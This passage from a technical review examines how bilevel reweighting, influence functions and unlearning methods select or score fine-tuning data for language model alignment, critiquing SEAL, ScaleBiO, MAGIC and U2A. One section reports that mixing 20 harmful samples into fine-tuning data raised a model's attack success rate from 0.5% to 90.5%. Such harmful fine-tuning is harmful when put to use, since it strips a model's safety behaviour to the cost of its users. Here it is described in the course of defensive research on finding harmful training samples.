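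Suppose two samples each have weight 0.5, and the first has a loss of 2.0 under the main model and 1.0 under the auxiliary model. The softmax derivative $\nabla_\omega w_1$ is $(0.25, -0.25)$ and the loss gap is 1. With a step size of 1, $\omega$ moves from $(0,0)$ to $(-0.25, 0.25)$, and the first sample's weight drops to $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or about 0.38.

### Dropping the auxiliary model

Shen and colleagues also offer a variant that saves memory by dropping the auxiliary model, which adds another set of trainable parameters and another training update at every step. They assume that a large model can fit every pool sample almost perfectly, which is the separability assumption again. The minimum weighted loss is then about zero for any weights, and the loss gap in part 4 becomes $\ell_j(\theta)$.

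The same step now uses a loss of 2.0 instead of a gap of 1.0, and the weight falls to $1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27. The table shows this case and two others.

| Loss under main model | Loss under auxiliary model | New weight, full method | New weight, memory-saving variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

In the variant, the weight of a drawn sample always falls, even if there is no gap or the trusted data made the sample easier to fit. A sample can gain weight only when training draws other samples, so what counts is its loss relative to theirs. Over one pass through the pool, if the steps are small and the main model hardly changes, the total change in $\omega_i$ is

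$$-\alpha\, w_i\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell),$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the weighted average loss. Starting from equal weights, this ranks the samples exactly by their loss under the main model.

Like Meta-Weight-Net, ranking by loss does not distinguish conflict from difficulty. Suppose a harmless but unusual poem has a loss of 3.0 under both models, and a harmful reply has losses of 2.0 and 1.0. The full method leaves the poem's weight unchanged and lowers the harmful reply's weight, while the variant lowers the poem's weight more than the reply's. The samples that SEAL ranked lowest for a Llama model include a reply that encourages someone to train a dog to attack people, but also a harmless sentence that says where the European University Association has its headquarters.

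Raising the penalty makes the variant worse if the model cannot fit the whole pool. Suppose the good sample in the one-parameter example has a weight of 0.25 and the bad one 0.75. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the main model's parameter is 0.86, close to the trusted optimum, and its losses are 0.02 on the good sample and 3.47 on the bad one. The variant correctly shifts weight to the good sample. With $\gamma = 100$, the parameter is $-0.49$, close to the optimum for the weighted pool. The losses are now 2.21 and 0.27, so the variant shifts weight to the bad sample. The full method shifts weight to the good sample in both cases.

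Shen and colleagues used the variant in their experiments with a very small penalty. The penalty started at 0 and rose by 0.02 or 0.03 per pass for two or three passes, so the equivalent constant stayed below 0.1 and the main model trained almost entirely on trusted data. The theory requires a much larger penalty, but the small one may be why the variant works at all.

It also means that we should get a similar ranking much more simply by fine-tuning a model on the trusted set, computing its loss on every pool sample and discarding the samples with the highest losses. None of the baselines in the SEAL experiments did this, so the reported gains over random selection are evidence for the ranking, but not for the two-level calculation behind it.

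The memory saving was also small in some of these experiments. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Shen and colleagues trained adapters with 6.9 million parameters. Both models can share the frozen weights, so the second model adds only its own adapters, which take about 28 MB at four bytes per number, or roughly 80 MB with the optimiser's running averages. The variant does save the computation of training the second model.

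### A convergence proof for one layer

Gradient descent might not find the best weights even with the right objective, because the penalised problem is not convex. Xiao and colleagues proved that it succeeds for a transformer with a single attention layer, using updates that leave out the auxiliary model. If the target $\epsilon$ is above a certain floor and the penalty is proportional to $\epsilon^{-1/2}$, the penalised loss falls to $\epsilon$ in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the starting loss divided by $\epsilon$.

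The theorem has demanding conditions. Both the pool and the trusted set must be separable, and the model's internal representation of the data must not be degenerate at the point where the guarantee begins. The vocabulary must also have at least $(N+N')D$ entries, where $N$ and $N'$ are the sizes of the pool and the trusted set and $D$ is the response length. The SEAL experiments had about 112,000 samples in each set. With responses of 100 tokens, the vocabulary would need about 22.4 million entries, whereas Llama 3's has about 128,000.

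These conditions seem to give the model enough freedom to fit the pool and the trusted set at the same time. If so, the theorem does not cover the case that selection is meant for, where the two conflict. The guarantee also applies only to the loss, not the weights. A model that can fit everything can reach a low penalised loss while harmful samples keep most of their weight.

The proof leaves out several features of training real models: many layers, random batches and stopping after two or three passes. The separability assumption is also doubtful, since fine-tuning stops well short of a perfect fit. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption one may have to estimate the inner minimum by further gradient descent and subtract it, which would require the auxiliary model again.

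### Weighting data sources at 32 billion parameters

*ScaleBiO* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the full penalty method, with both models, to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 on eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The largest model in the earlier two-level work it lists had 1.5 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, two copies of Qwen take 128 GB of the 640 GB available. The optimiser's running averages for both copies, at four bytes per number, would take the other 512 GB and leave no room for gradients. *ScaleBiO* therefore updated only one randomly chosen block of each model's parameters at a time.

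ScaleBiO learns one weight per data source, so it cannot remove a single mislabelled pair from an otherwise good source. The instruction-following data came from 18 sources with 4.2 million samples in total, and the mathematics data came from 10 sources with 2.4 million. To learn the instruction-following weights, Pan and colleagues drew 3,000 samples from each source and made three passes with a fixed penalty of 100. They then drew 10,000 training samples in the learned proportions and fine-tuned the model on them.

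On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 87.1% with learned weights and 78.1% with equal weights. On MATH, a harder test, the scores were 59.8% and 54.0%. Two other selection methods ran out of memory at this size, so equal weighting was the only comparison.

The learned weights make these gains hard to explain. Pan and colleagues do not list the weights for the 32-billion-parameter model. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2, the three largest of the ten weights were 0.132, 0.125 and 0.102, compared with 0.1 under equal weighting. That small change in the mix supposedly raised its GSM8K score from 65.0% to 74.1%. The scores have no error bars, and repeated training runs would show how much of the difference is due to the weights.

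For instruction following, the weights were far from equal, but they varied widely between models. Qwen-2-7B put 94.5% of its weight on one source, SlimOrca, while Llama-3-8B put 71% on another, WildChat. The top three sources for Gemma-2-9B were Portuguese, Korean and Italian versions of Alpaca, which Pan and colleagues had included as irrelevant data. They suspect the differences come from each model's pretraining data. It may also be that many different mixtures work about equally well, in which case a source's weight is weak evidence of its quality.

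Their convergence theorem covers only strongly convex inner problems. It also sets the penalty to $K^{1/7}$ for a run of $K$ steps, so a penalty of 100 would require $10^{14}$ steps. The theorem therefore does not describe the runs they carried out.

### One weight per sample, a few draws each

Learning a separate weight for every sample is harder. Ivanova and Ablin (2023), in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, found that when the weights and the model train together, the weights tend to concentrate on a few samples and the model then generalises badly. They suggest this is one reason practitioners seldom use the method.

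They demonstrated the problem with a linear classifier and 8,000 images of handwritten digits, 90% of which had wrong labels. Their algorithm used second derivatives instead of a penalty, but it also updated the weights and the model together. When the weights learned much too slowly, accuracy stayed around 10% for all 12,000 steps. Over a wide middle range of speeds, the algorithm found the 800 correct labels and did almost as well as training on those alone, but the slow end took about 1,000 times as long as the fast end. When the weights learned faster still, they became sparse and accuracy fell, and at the extreme one image had all the weight.

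Their theory explains the collapse for small models. If the weights change much faster than the model and settle, at most $p$ of them stay above zero, where $p$ is the number of parameters. This bound has no effect for a language model, since even SEAL's adapters have far more parameters than the pool has samples. But the memory-saving variant also tends to collapse, for a different reason. For a fixed main model, its objective is linear in the weights, so the best choice is to put all the weight on the sample with the lowest loss. The full method subtracts a minimum that makes the objective nonlinear in the weights, so the best choice can be to spread the weight across samples.

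Stopping early avoids the collapse. In a small regression experiment by Ivanova and Ablin, the weights had picked out the right group of points after 1,000 steps and stayed well spread until about step 5,000. Training a model to convergence with those intermediate weights gave good results. SEAL also stops early and then trains a new model on the selected data.

However, each weight then depends on very few observations. With 112,000 samples and batches of 64, one pass takes 1,750 steps, and three passes draw each sample only three times. By contrast, ScaleBiO's three passes over 3,000 samples per source give each source weight about 9,000 draws.

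Three draws per sample may be too few, because the models change between draws and not every draw gives a clear reading. In the full method, the two models start out identical, so samples drawn early in the first pass have a gap near zero and their weights hardly move. In the memory-saving variant, the number of draws affects the ranking directly, because every draw lowers the sample's weight. If training drew samples at random with replacement instead of making complete passes, about 5% of the pool would never be drawn in the same number of steps, and those samples would tend to rank near the top.

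The softmax also makes the gradients very small. With 112,000 equal weights, the derivative of a weight with respect to its own $\omega$ is about $9 \times 10^{-6}$. At SEAL's learning rate of 0.005, a plain gradient step with a loss gap of 1 would change the weight by less than one part in 10 million. Shen and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so the weights do move. But this division can also shrink the difference between a large loss and a small one, which the ranking depends on.

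Weighting networks don't need many draws of each sample, because every sample helps train the same parameters. However, learning a separate weight for each sample can account for a conflict that the text alone does not reveal.

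## How well the scores predict what training does

Every score that is practical to compute leaves something out, such as the curvature of the loss or the later training steps. Researchers test how much this matters by changing the data, training again and comparing the result with the prediction.

### Testing a score by retraining

Leave-one-out retraining is the most direct test, but a single sample's effect is usually much smaller than the difference between two runs with different random seeds. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for the effects of single samples and 30 for the seed noise. Even perfect scores would then have a correlation of only 0.03 with the measured effects. If we instead remove random groups of 4,096 samples and the effects add up, the standard deviation of the group effects is 64 and the correlation rises to 0.9. *RL-IF* (2026), which traces the behaviour of simulated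 robots to their training experience, uses groups of this size because single samples are too noisy.

The usual group test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). A researcher draws random subsets of the training data, and retrains the model without each one. If every sample starts with a weight of 1, the predicted change in the outer objective from removing a subset $S$ is

$$\widehat{\Delta F}(S) = -\sum_{i \in S} s_i.$$

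The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. It is 1 if the scores put the subsets in the right order and about 0 if they are useless. Most papers compute it for each test example and report the average.

A high LDS does not guarantee good data selection. LDS ignores the size of the predictions, so scores that are ten times too large get the same LDS as correct ones. It is also measured on random subsets, which resemble one another, whereas selection removes samples from one end of the ranking. Those samples are often similar, and their combined effect may differ from the sum of their individual effects.

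Removing the top-ranked samples is closer to what selection does. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports results for language models retrained from scratch without the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked samples, at most 0.6% of the data, but it covers only four test texts. Such tests need a control because removing any data may raise the loss. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) includes a control that retrains GPT-2 after removing data at random.

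When retraining is too expensive, researchers often plant known errors in the data and check whether the scores find them. This tests whether the scores can detect errors, but not whether they correctly predict the effects of training.

### Non-convex losses

Influence functions agree well with retraining for convex models such as logistic regression, but often poorly for neural networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the mismatch into five parts and measures them on tasks including image classification and language modelling. Three parts account for most of the mismatch, and all three arise because the influence formula and retraining compute different quantities.

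One reason influence scores can mispredict retraining is that the formula describes how a fully trained model would shift, while retraining starts again from the initial parameters. Take a model with parameters $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero, and two samples with losses $(a+b-1)^2$ and $(a-1)^2$. Training on both gives $a=1$, $b=0$. If we delete the second sample and continue training, the parameters stay the same because the model already fits the first sample. If we retrain from zero without the second sample, gradient descent reaches $a=b=0.5$. The second sample's influence score is zero, which is right for continued training but wrong for retraining.

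Damping is another source of mismatch, because it keeps the parameters close to their current values, while retraining has no such restriction. The third source is incomplete training: if developers stopped the original run early, much of the change in a further run comes from the extra training rather than the missing sample. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in this respect. The other two sources of mismatch, the straight-line approximation and the inexact solution for $H^{-1}\nabla F$, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

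They then looked for a question that the formula does answer well, and called the result the proximal Bregman response function. It gives the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} D_j(\theta, \theta_0) + \epsilon\,\ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the current model and $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes sample $i$. The Bregman divergence $D_j$ measures how far the prediction on sample $j$ has moved from the current model's prediction. For a squared-error loss it is the squared difference between the two predictions. With $\epsilon = 0$ the current model is already the best solution, even if training stopped early. The expression therefore describes a small adjustment that removes one sample's effect while leaving the other predictions as they are.

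Some researchers now judge influence estimates against this function rather than against retraining, as in *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026). That is reasonable for unlearning, which starts from the trained model. But a developer who selects data usually intends to fine-tune again from an earlier checkpoint, so the estimates need to agree with retraining.

### Near-exact estimates with a fixed seed

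Despite the mismatch, the derivative with respect to a sample's weight may still be useful for neural networks. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computed it exactly with REPLAY, without assuming that training has converged or that the loss is convex.

They also removed the seed noise from the test. If $f$ is the measured outcome of retraining and $\hat f$ is the prediction, the expected squared error is

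$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f),$$

where the average is over random seeds. No prediction based on the data alone can reduce the second term. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fixed the initial parameters and the data order, so that the outcome depended only on which samples they removed.

For Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with adapters on three instruction datasets, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97 when 1% of the data was removed. EK-FAC and TRAK, a method based on randomly projected gradients, did no better than chance. For an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the existing methods about 0.25. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, while EK-FAC and TRAK were wrong by orders of magnitude. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EK-FAC and TRAK, because they are meant to predict the average over seeds and the test used one particular run.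 Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that much of their error comes from their approximations rather than from the use of a local derivative.

A test on a language model gave even better results. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter model on 2,048 passages from children's stories and checked the predictions against 300 retrained models. The exact derivative had an LDS of 0.995 with 1% of the passages removed and 0.996 with 5% removed. For an image classifier trained from random parameters, the figures were 0.91 and 0.78. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the gap, but the results are encouraging for fine-tuning, where every run starts from the same checkpoint.

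Each outcome we want to explain needs its own pass, which takes 3–5 times as much computation as training. Chen and colleagues tried to cover 500 test examples with fewer passes, but their best method had an LDS of only 0.39 with 50 passes and 0.55 with 100. Data selection needs only one pass, because a single pass can handle any weighted combination of test examples, including the average loss over a trusted set. For the 40-GPU-hour preference-training run described earlier, one pass would score all 209,000 pairs in about 120–200 GPU-hours, while retraining once without each pair would take 8.4 million GPU-hours.

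Three conditions limit what these results mean for alignment data:

- **Smooth training.** As with other metagradients, the outcome has to change smoothly with the weights. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand were often enough, but the scores then ignore any data used in those steps.
- **The same run.** Removed samples get a weight of zero and leave gaps in their batches. A developer who trains on a smaller dataset will regroup the batches and probably use a new seed. Averaging the scores over several seeds should help, at several times the cost.
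- **Small changes.** MAGIC's accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20% of the data, and data selection often removes half.

The tests also used ordinary prediction losses rather than the DPO loss or a measure of safety. Accurate derivatives do not guarantee that selecting data with them will improve a model much. When Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to choose instruction data for the same Gemma model, its MMLU accuracy rose by only about one point.

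### Searching for harmful samples

Most results that cast doubt on the scores come from scores that take less compute and from a different kind of test. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) mixed 20 harmful samples with varying numbers of harmless ones and used adapters to fine-tune two 7-billion-parameter models on the mixtures. They then prompted each model to produce a harmful response and checked whether the training sample with the highest influence was one of the 20. They compared three influence methods with a simple search for samples whose internal representations resembled those of the response. The table shows how often each method ranked a harmful sample first for the Llama 2 model.

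| Harmful share of the data | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

Two of the methods did far worse than chance in the last row, where a random choice would be right 8% of the time. For a response about insider trading, they ranked an explanation of linear regression highest. One possible reason is that the model had already fitted the harmful samples, which would make their gradients small.

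Representation similarity was also limited, as it almost always found at least one harmful sample but missed many others. When 8% of the data was harmful, the 20 samples most similar to a response included only about half of the harmful ones for Llama 2 and 16% for the Mistral model.

The harmful samples mattered as a group. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data alone left the attack success rate at 0.5%, while including the 20 harmful samples raised it to 90.5%. But removing just one might have had almost no effect, because the other 19 taught the same behaviour. A score could therefore accurately predict the effect of removing a single sample and still fail this test. Such a score would be of little use to an auditor who wants to find the whole group.

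Li, Zhao and colleagues also tested selection directly on three other datasets by fine-tuning the models on the samples that each method ranked as most influential. Representation similarity gave better models on the emotion and grammar tasks, and all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic. This is stronger evidence against the low-compute scores because it does not depend on a guess about which samples should be influential.

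They suggest three causes: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence, and a weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. The first two are plausible. LiSSA and the plain dot product often gave nearly identical results, so LiSSA was probably correcting for very little of the curvature. As evidence for the third, they show that harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, although only harmful fine-tuning destroyed the model's safety. But an influence score depends on the direction of the movement as well as the distance. Movements of the same distance can have opposite effects on the outer objective, so this result is not evidence against the definition of influence.

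These findings are compatible with the MAGIC results. MAGIC predicts how removing random groups of training samples changes the loss in one exactly repeatable run, whereas the sceptical tests checked whether rough approximations could pick out single samples from a redundant group.

### Finding mistaken labels for reward models

Scores that take little compute did better at finding bad labels in preference data. Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful conversations and flipped some labels to imitate biased annotators. In one version they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour long responses, and in another 4.17% to favour flattery. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each version and scored every pair against held-out pairs without the bias.

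Min and colleagues measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a flipped pair ranks above an unflipped one, which is 0.5 by chance. Influence scores reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for methods based on distance from the held-out pairs or on the reward model's uncertainty. At the same rate of false alarms, the scores also detected more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o did, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for flattery. Word count would have been another useful baseline for length, since they chose which labels to flip by response length.

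Real errors are a better test than planted ones. Min and colleagues also scored the original dataset for length bias and asked people to check the 100 pairs that looked most harmful, along with 100 random pairs.

| Pairs checked | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most harmful scores | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

An annotator who reads the flagged pairs will find errors 3.6 times as fast. Deleting those pairs unread would remove 47 mislabelled pairs but also 38 correctly labelled ones.

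Fifty held-out pairs were enough for accurate detection if they came from the same dataset. When Min and colleagues used pairs from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC fell to 0.62.

They also simulated an expert who labels a few pairs and a non-expert who labels many. The two weighted qualities such as correctness and verbosity differently. They used influence scores to find which of the non-expert's labels conflicted with the expert's, and adjusting the non-expert's priorities accordingly raised agreement between the two by 15.8%. But both simulated labellers were formulas that used the same quality ratings, and real people would also disagree about the ratings.

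None of this shows that the scores predict effects accurately. Min and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare their approximation with exact influence on a model of this size. When they flipped the labels of pairs scored as harmful and retrained the reward model, its accuracy improved. But they measured accuracy on the same kinds of unbiased pairs they had used to define the scores, so the improvement is only weak evidence of better overall quality.

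### Training on each third of the pairs

Zhang and colleagues used the experiment with thirds, mentioned earlier, to test whether high-scoring preference pairs make good training data. They drew 5,000 pairs for training, 3,000 for validation and 300 for testing from UltraFeedback, and used Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B. After SFT, they trained each model with DPO for five passes through the training pairs. After each pass, they scored every pair by the dot product of its gradient with the gradient of the validation loss, with higher scores meaning more helpful pairs. They then continued training from that checkpoint separately on the lowest-, middle- and highest-scoring thirds.

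| Third | Loss on the test pairs | Average margin on the test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | Rose | Fell below zero |
| Middle scores | Fell steadily | Rose |
| Highest scores | Fell, then rose | Kept rising |

The pattern was similar in both models. It also appeared when Zhang and colleagues used overlapping groups, each containing 60% of the pairs, so adding middle-scoring pairs did not fix the poor results at either end of the score range.

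They concluded that the best pairs are those with middling scores, and proposed the truncated influence function. It keeps a pair $d$ only if

$$\delta_{\text{small}} < \text{IF}(d) < \delta_{\text{large}},$$

where $\text{IF}(d)$ is the score and the two limits are percentiles that the developer has to tune. This is a selection rule added to the usual score and not a more accurate estimate of influence.

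The rule worked well for Pythia-410M, a model small enough to make computing every gradient practical. After DPO on the selected pairs, the model won 85.4% of comparisons with its SFT version on UltraFeedback prompts. The win rate was 75.3% after training on all the pairs and 76.0% after training on a random 56% of them, so the benefit did not come simply from using less data. Scores that need less compute and no gradients did about as well.

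### Why the highest-scoring third did badly

Zhang and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, blame overfitting to an imperfect validation set. They support this with a calculation in which a fraction $\eta$ of the validation data is corrupted. The correlation between a pair's true and measured scores is then

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_w^2 + \tau^2}},$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the true scores and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the added noise, which grows with $\eta^2$. If the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.71.

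The calculation shows that noise makes the ranking less reliable, but not that the middle third should beat the top third. If both the true scores and the noise follow normal distributions, a pair with a higher measured score still has a higher expected true score. Noise would shrink the differences between the thirds without reversing their order. Reversing it takes a systematic error, such as a bias toward long answers in both the training and validation labels. Comparing the losses on the validation and test pairs would help identify the cause. If only the test loss rose, the likely cause would be overfitting to the validation set.

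A simpler explanation is that the scores are only local. Suppose the outer objective is $(\theta-1)^2$, the model starts at $\theta=0$, and every pair in the top third pushes $\theta$ upwards. Each pair has a helpful score at the start, and the objective falls from 1 to 0 as $\theta$ reaches 1. If training continues to $\theta=3$, the objective rises to 4. The scores correctly predicted the effect of the first steps but did not cover the later ones. This matches the experiment, where training on the top third lowered the test loss at first.

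Replacing the Hessian with the identity could produce the same curve, as in the earlier example of a sample that looked helpful after one step but harmful after three. Rescoring the pairs with EK-FAC or an exact metagradient would show whether curvature is responsible.

The DPO loss flattens at large margins, which explains how the test loss and the average margin could rise together, but not why the top third caused both to rise.

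The same flattening affects which pairs end up in the middle. Pairs the model has already learned score near zero, while pairs where it strongly favours the opposite label tend to get very high or very low scores. The middle third therefore probably contains fewer mistaken labels. Training on it may also change the model more gently, although optimisers such as Adam rescale their steps, which would cancel some of that difference. A fairer comparison would stop each run after the model had moved the same distance, and include a random third as a control.

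### The same pair in different models

A pair's score depends on the model's margin and gradients, so it will differ between models even if the text and label stay the same. For example, a pair in which a two-sentence answer is preferred to a long one may help a model that rambles but harm one that already leaves out important details.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their experiments that this happens in practice. Selections for two models in the same family, such as two sizes of Pythia, overlapped more than selections for models from different families. This shows that the rankings depend on the model, but it does not prove that any pair helped one model and harmed another. Some of the disagreement could be noise, which one could measure by comparing selections from two runs of the same model.

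They also compared training on all the pairs with training only on those GPT-4 had rated highly, a selection that doesn't depend on the model being trained. On Vicuna-Bench, filtering raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate over its SFT version from 73.8% to 80.3%, but lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's from 62.1% to 52.2%. Vicuna-Bench has only 80 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about five points and the drop could be due to chance. On AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts, filtering raised Llama's win rate by 2.7 points and left Qwen's unchanged.

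The evidence supports scoring data separately for each model, but it remains uncertain whether the same pair can help one model and harm another. A direct test would train two models on pairs scored as helpful for one and harmful for the other.

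## Choosing which rejected responses to unlearn

Feng and colleagues built Unlearning to Align (U2A) on the unlearning score derived earlier. The method scores a pool of rejected responses, selects some to unlearn and gives each a weight, with the aim of raising the average reward of the model's text.

Unlearning is appealing because bad examples cost little to collect. Users report them, and testers who deliberately attack a model produce many more, whereas someone with the right skills usually has to write good answers. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) argued that a developer who only wants to stop harmful output can use gradient ascent, which reverses normal training so that each step makes the harmful text less probable. The paper also conceded that without examples of helpful answers, we do not know which direction leads to good responses.

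### Unlearning random groups

Feng and colleagues drew 150 random groups of 32 rejected responses and unlearned each group from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Unlearning some groups improved alignment, while unlearning others worsened it. They found the same pattern on SafeRLHF (harmful requests), UltraFeedback (general helpfulness) and HaluEval (invented facts). The size of the effect varied widely.

They attribute the difference to each group's share of low-reward tokens, meaning tokens with below-average rewards. A reward model called Beaver supplied the token rewards. The threshold between mostly helpful and mostly harmful groups was 60% on SafeRLHF, as noted earlier, and 57.5% on the other two datasets.

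The evidence has some weaknesses. Reward models usually learn to score whole responses, so their scores partway through a response may mean little. Feng and colleagues also set the dividing line separately for each dataset. If they chose it after seeing the results, the separation would look cleaner than it is. Some of the variation between groups must be noise from sampling and scoring the model's responses, but noise alone would not produce a relationship with token rewards.

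### How U2A selects and weights texts

U2A looks for weights that solve

$$\min_{w} \; -J(\theta^*(w)) + \mu \sum_i \sqrt{w_i},$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $\theta^*(w)$ is the model after unlearning with weights $w$. The weights are non-negative and add up to one. The second term is the sparsity penalty, with $\mu = 0.5$ in the experiments. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Compute the marginal gain of every text in the pool, select the $M$ texts with the highest gains and give each a weight of $1/M$. In the experiments, $M$ was between 1,024 and 2,048.
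2. Solve the inner problem by gradient descent, which unlearns the selected texts with their current weights.
3. Recompute the gains with the resulting model and add the $N$ best texts not yet selected.
4. Adjust the weights of all the selected texts.
5. If the round lowered the outer objective by 0.01 or less, stop and return the previous round's selection. Otherwise go back to step 2, for up to 10 rounds.

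The marginal gain of text $k$ is the rate at which the outer objective improves as its weight increases:

$$\Delta_k = -\nabla J(\theta^*)^\top \Big[\sum_i w_i \nabla^2 \ell_i(\theta^*) + 2\lambda I\Big]^{-1} \nabla \ell_k(\theta^*) \; - \; \frac{\mu}{2\sqrt{w_k}}.$$

The first part is the influence score at the current model, and the second is the slope of the penalty. Feng and colleagues describe solving for the inverse with conjugate gradients, but their implementation replaces the Hessian of each text's loss with the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 1$ and weights that sum to one, the bracket becomes $3I$, so U2A ranks texts by the dot product of two gradients. This ranking is exact in step 1, apart from the penalty, but in later rounds it ignores differences in curvature.

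For step 4, Feng and colleagues use mirror descent, which multiplies each weight by a factor and then rescales them all:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\eta g_j}}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the outer objective with respect to $w_i$, and $\eta$ is the step size. If two texts each have a weight of 0.5, their slopes are $-1$ and $1$, and the step size is 0.5, their new weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Under this rule, a positive weight can shrink towards zero but never reach it, so a text that U2A has selected stays selected. The number of texts added in each round and the stopping rule limit the size of the selection.

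Rescoring between rounds should stop U2A from adding a text whose content it has already unlearned. But the first batch contains over a thousand texts chosen from a single set of scores, so rescoring can't prevent duplicates within it. The weight update could still reduce the duplicates' influence.

### The sparsity penalty

The square-root penalty is concave, as explained earlier, although Feng and colleagues chose it for being strictly convex. *Methods for Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery under Simplex Constraints* (Li, Rangapuram and Slawski, 2016) gives a short proof that no convex penalty can favour sparse weights. Such a penalty would have to be lower when one sample has all the weight than when all samples share it equally. But equal weights are the average of the single-sample solutions, and a convex function at an average of points is never higher than the average of its values at those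 points.

Because the penalty's slope is infinite at zero weight, the formula gives every unselected text a marginal gain of minus infinity. The ranking makes sense only if the algorithm ignores the penalty for these texts. That is reasonable, since the penalty treats them all alike, but U2A is then no longer ranking texts by the gain in its stated objective.

Li and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of $\sum_i w_i^2$ instead. This term also favours a few large weights, and its slope is zero at zero weight, so the marginal gain of an unselected text would equal its influence score.

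The infinite slope also undermines the convergence result. Feng and colleagues state that after $t$ rounds the objective is within

$$\frac{8L + 4\varepsilon_1}{t+3}$$

of the best value, or of a local optimum if the problem is not convex. Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the initial error, and $L$ limits how fast the slope of the objective can change. With the square-root penalty no finite $L$ exists, so the bound says nothing. The same applies to their conclusion that a small unlearning set is enough, because the size they derive is also proportional to $L + \varepsilon_1$.

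The penalty can also be large compared with the reward. For 1,024 equal weights it is $0.5 \times \sqrt{1024} = 16$, and for 2,048 it is 22.6, so doubling the selection would lower the objective only if it raised the reward by more than 6.6. The largest improvement over the starting model on UltraFeedback was about 6.2. If the objective uses the same reward scale as the reported results, U2A would have to concentrate the weight on relatively few texts or stop after very few rounds.

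According to another theorem, if alignment can still be improved, some change in the weights raises the reward without making the unlearning worse. The proof finds a suitable direction and then rescales the weights to add up to one, which changes the direction. With two texts, the only possible change is to move weight from one to the other. If moving it one way raises the reward but worsens the unlearning, and moving it the other way does the opposite, no permitted change satisfies the theorem. A suitable change is much more likely to exist with thousands of texts, but the proof does not guarantee it.

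### Unlearning has no natural end point

Besides relying on the doubtful convexity assumption discussed earlier, gradient ascent has the practical problem that the log-probability of a text can fall without limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) found that plain gradient ascent leads to catastrophic collapse, in which the model's usefulness quickly drops to zero and the quality of forgetting improves briefly before dropping too. This happens because each step can shift the model's output by a constant amount, so the model keeps moving away from where it started.

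In U2A's inner problem, the ridge term $\lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$ eventually stops this movement, at a distance that depends on $\lambda$. Suppose a one-parameter model gives a bad text the probability $\sigma(\theta)$ and starts at $\theta = 0$. With a weight of 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the score predicts that $\theta$ will move to $-0.25$, and the true solution is $-0.285$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the prediction is $-25$ and the true solution is almost $-50$. The score underestimates the movement because of the negative curvature mentioned earlier, which strengthens the push away from the text as the text becomes less probable.

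Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the method introduced in that paper, moves away more slowly. It resembles DPO with only rejected responses, and its loss for one text is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\big(-\beta\, s_\theta(y)\big),$$

where $s_\theta(y)$ is again the change in the text's log-probability since the start. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2\sigma(\beta s_\theta(y))$. This factor is 1 at the start, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it falls to about 0.09 once the log-probability has dropped by 30. NPO and gradient ascent therefore give every text the same score at the starting model, so the first batch that U2A selects should be the same for both.

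### Results on harmful requests

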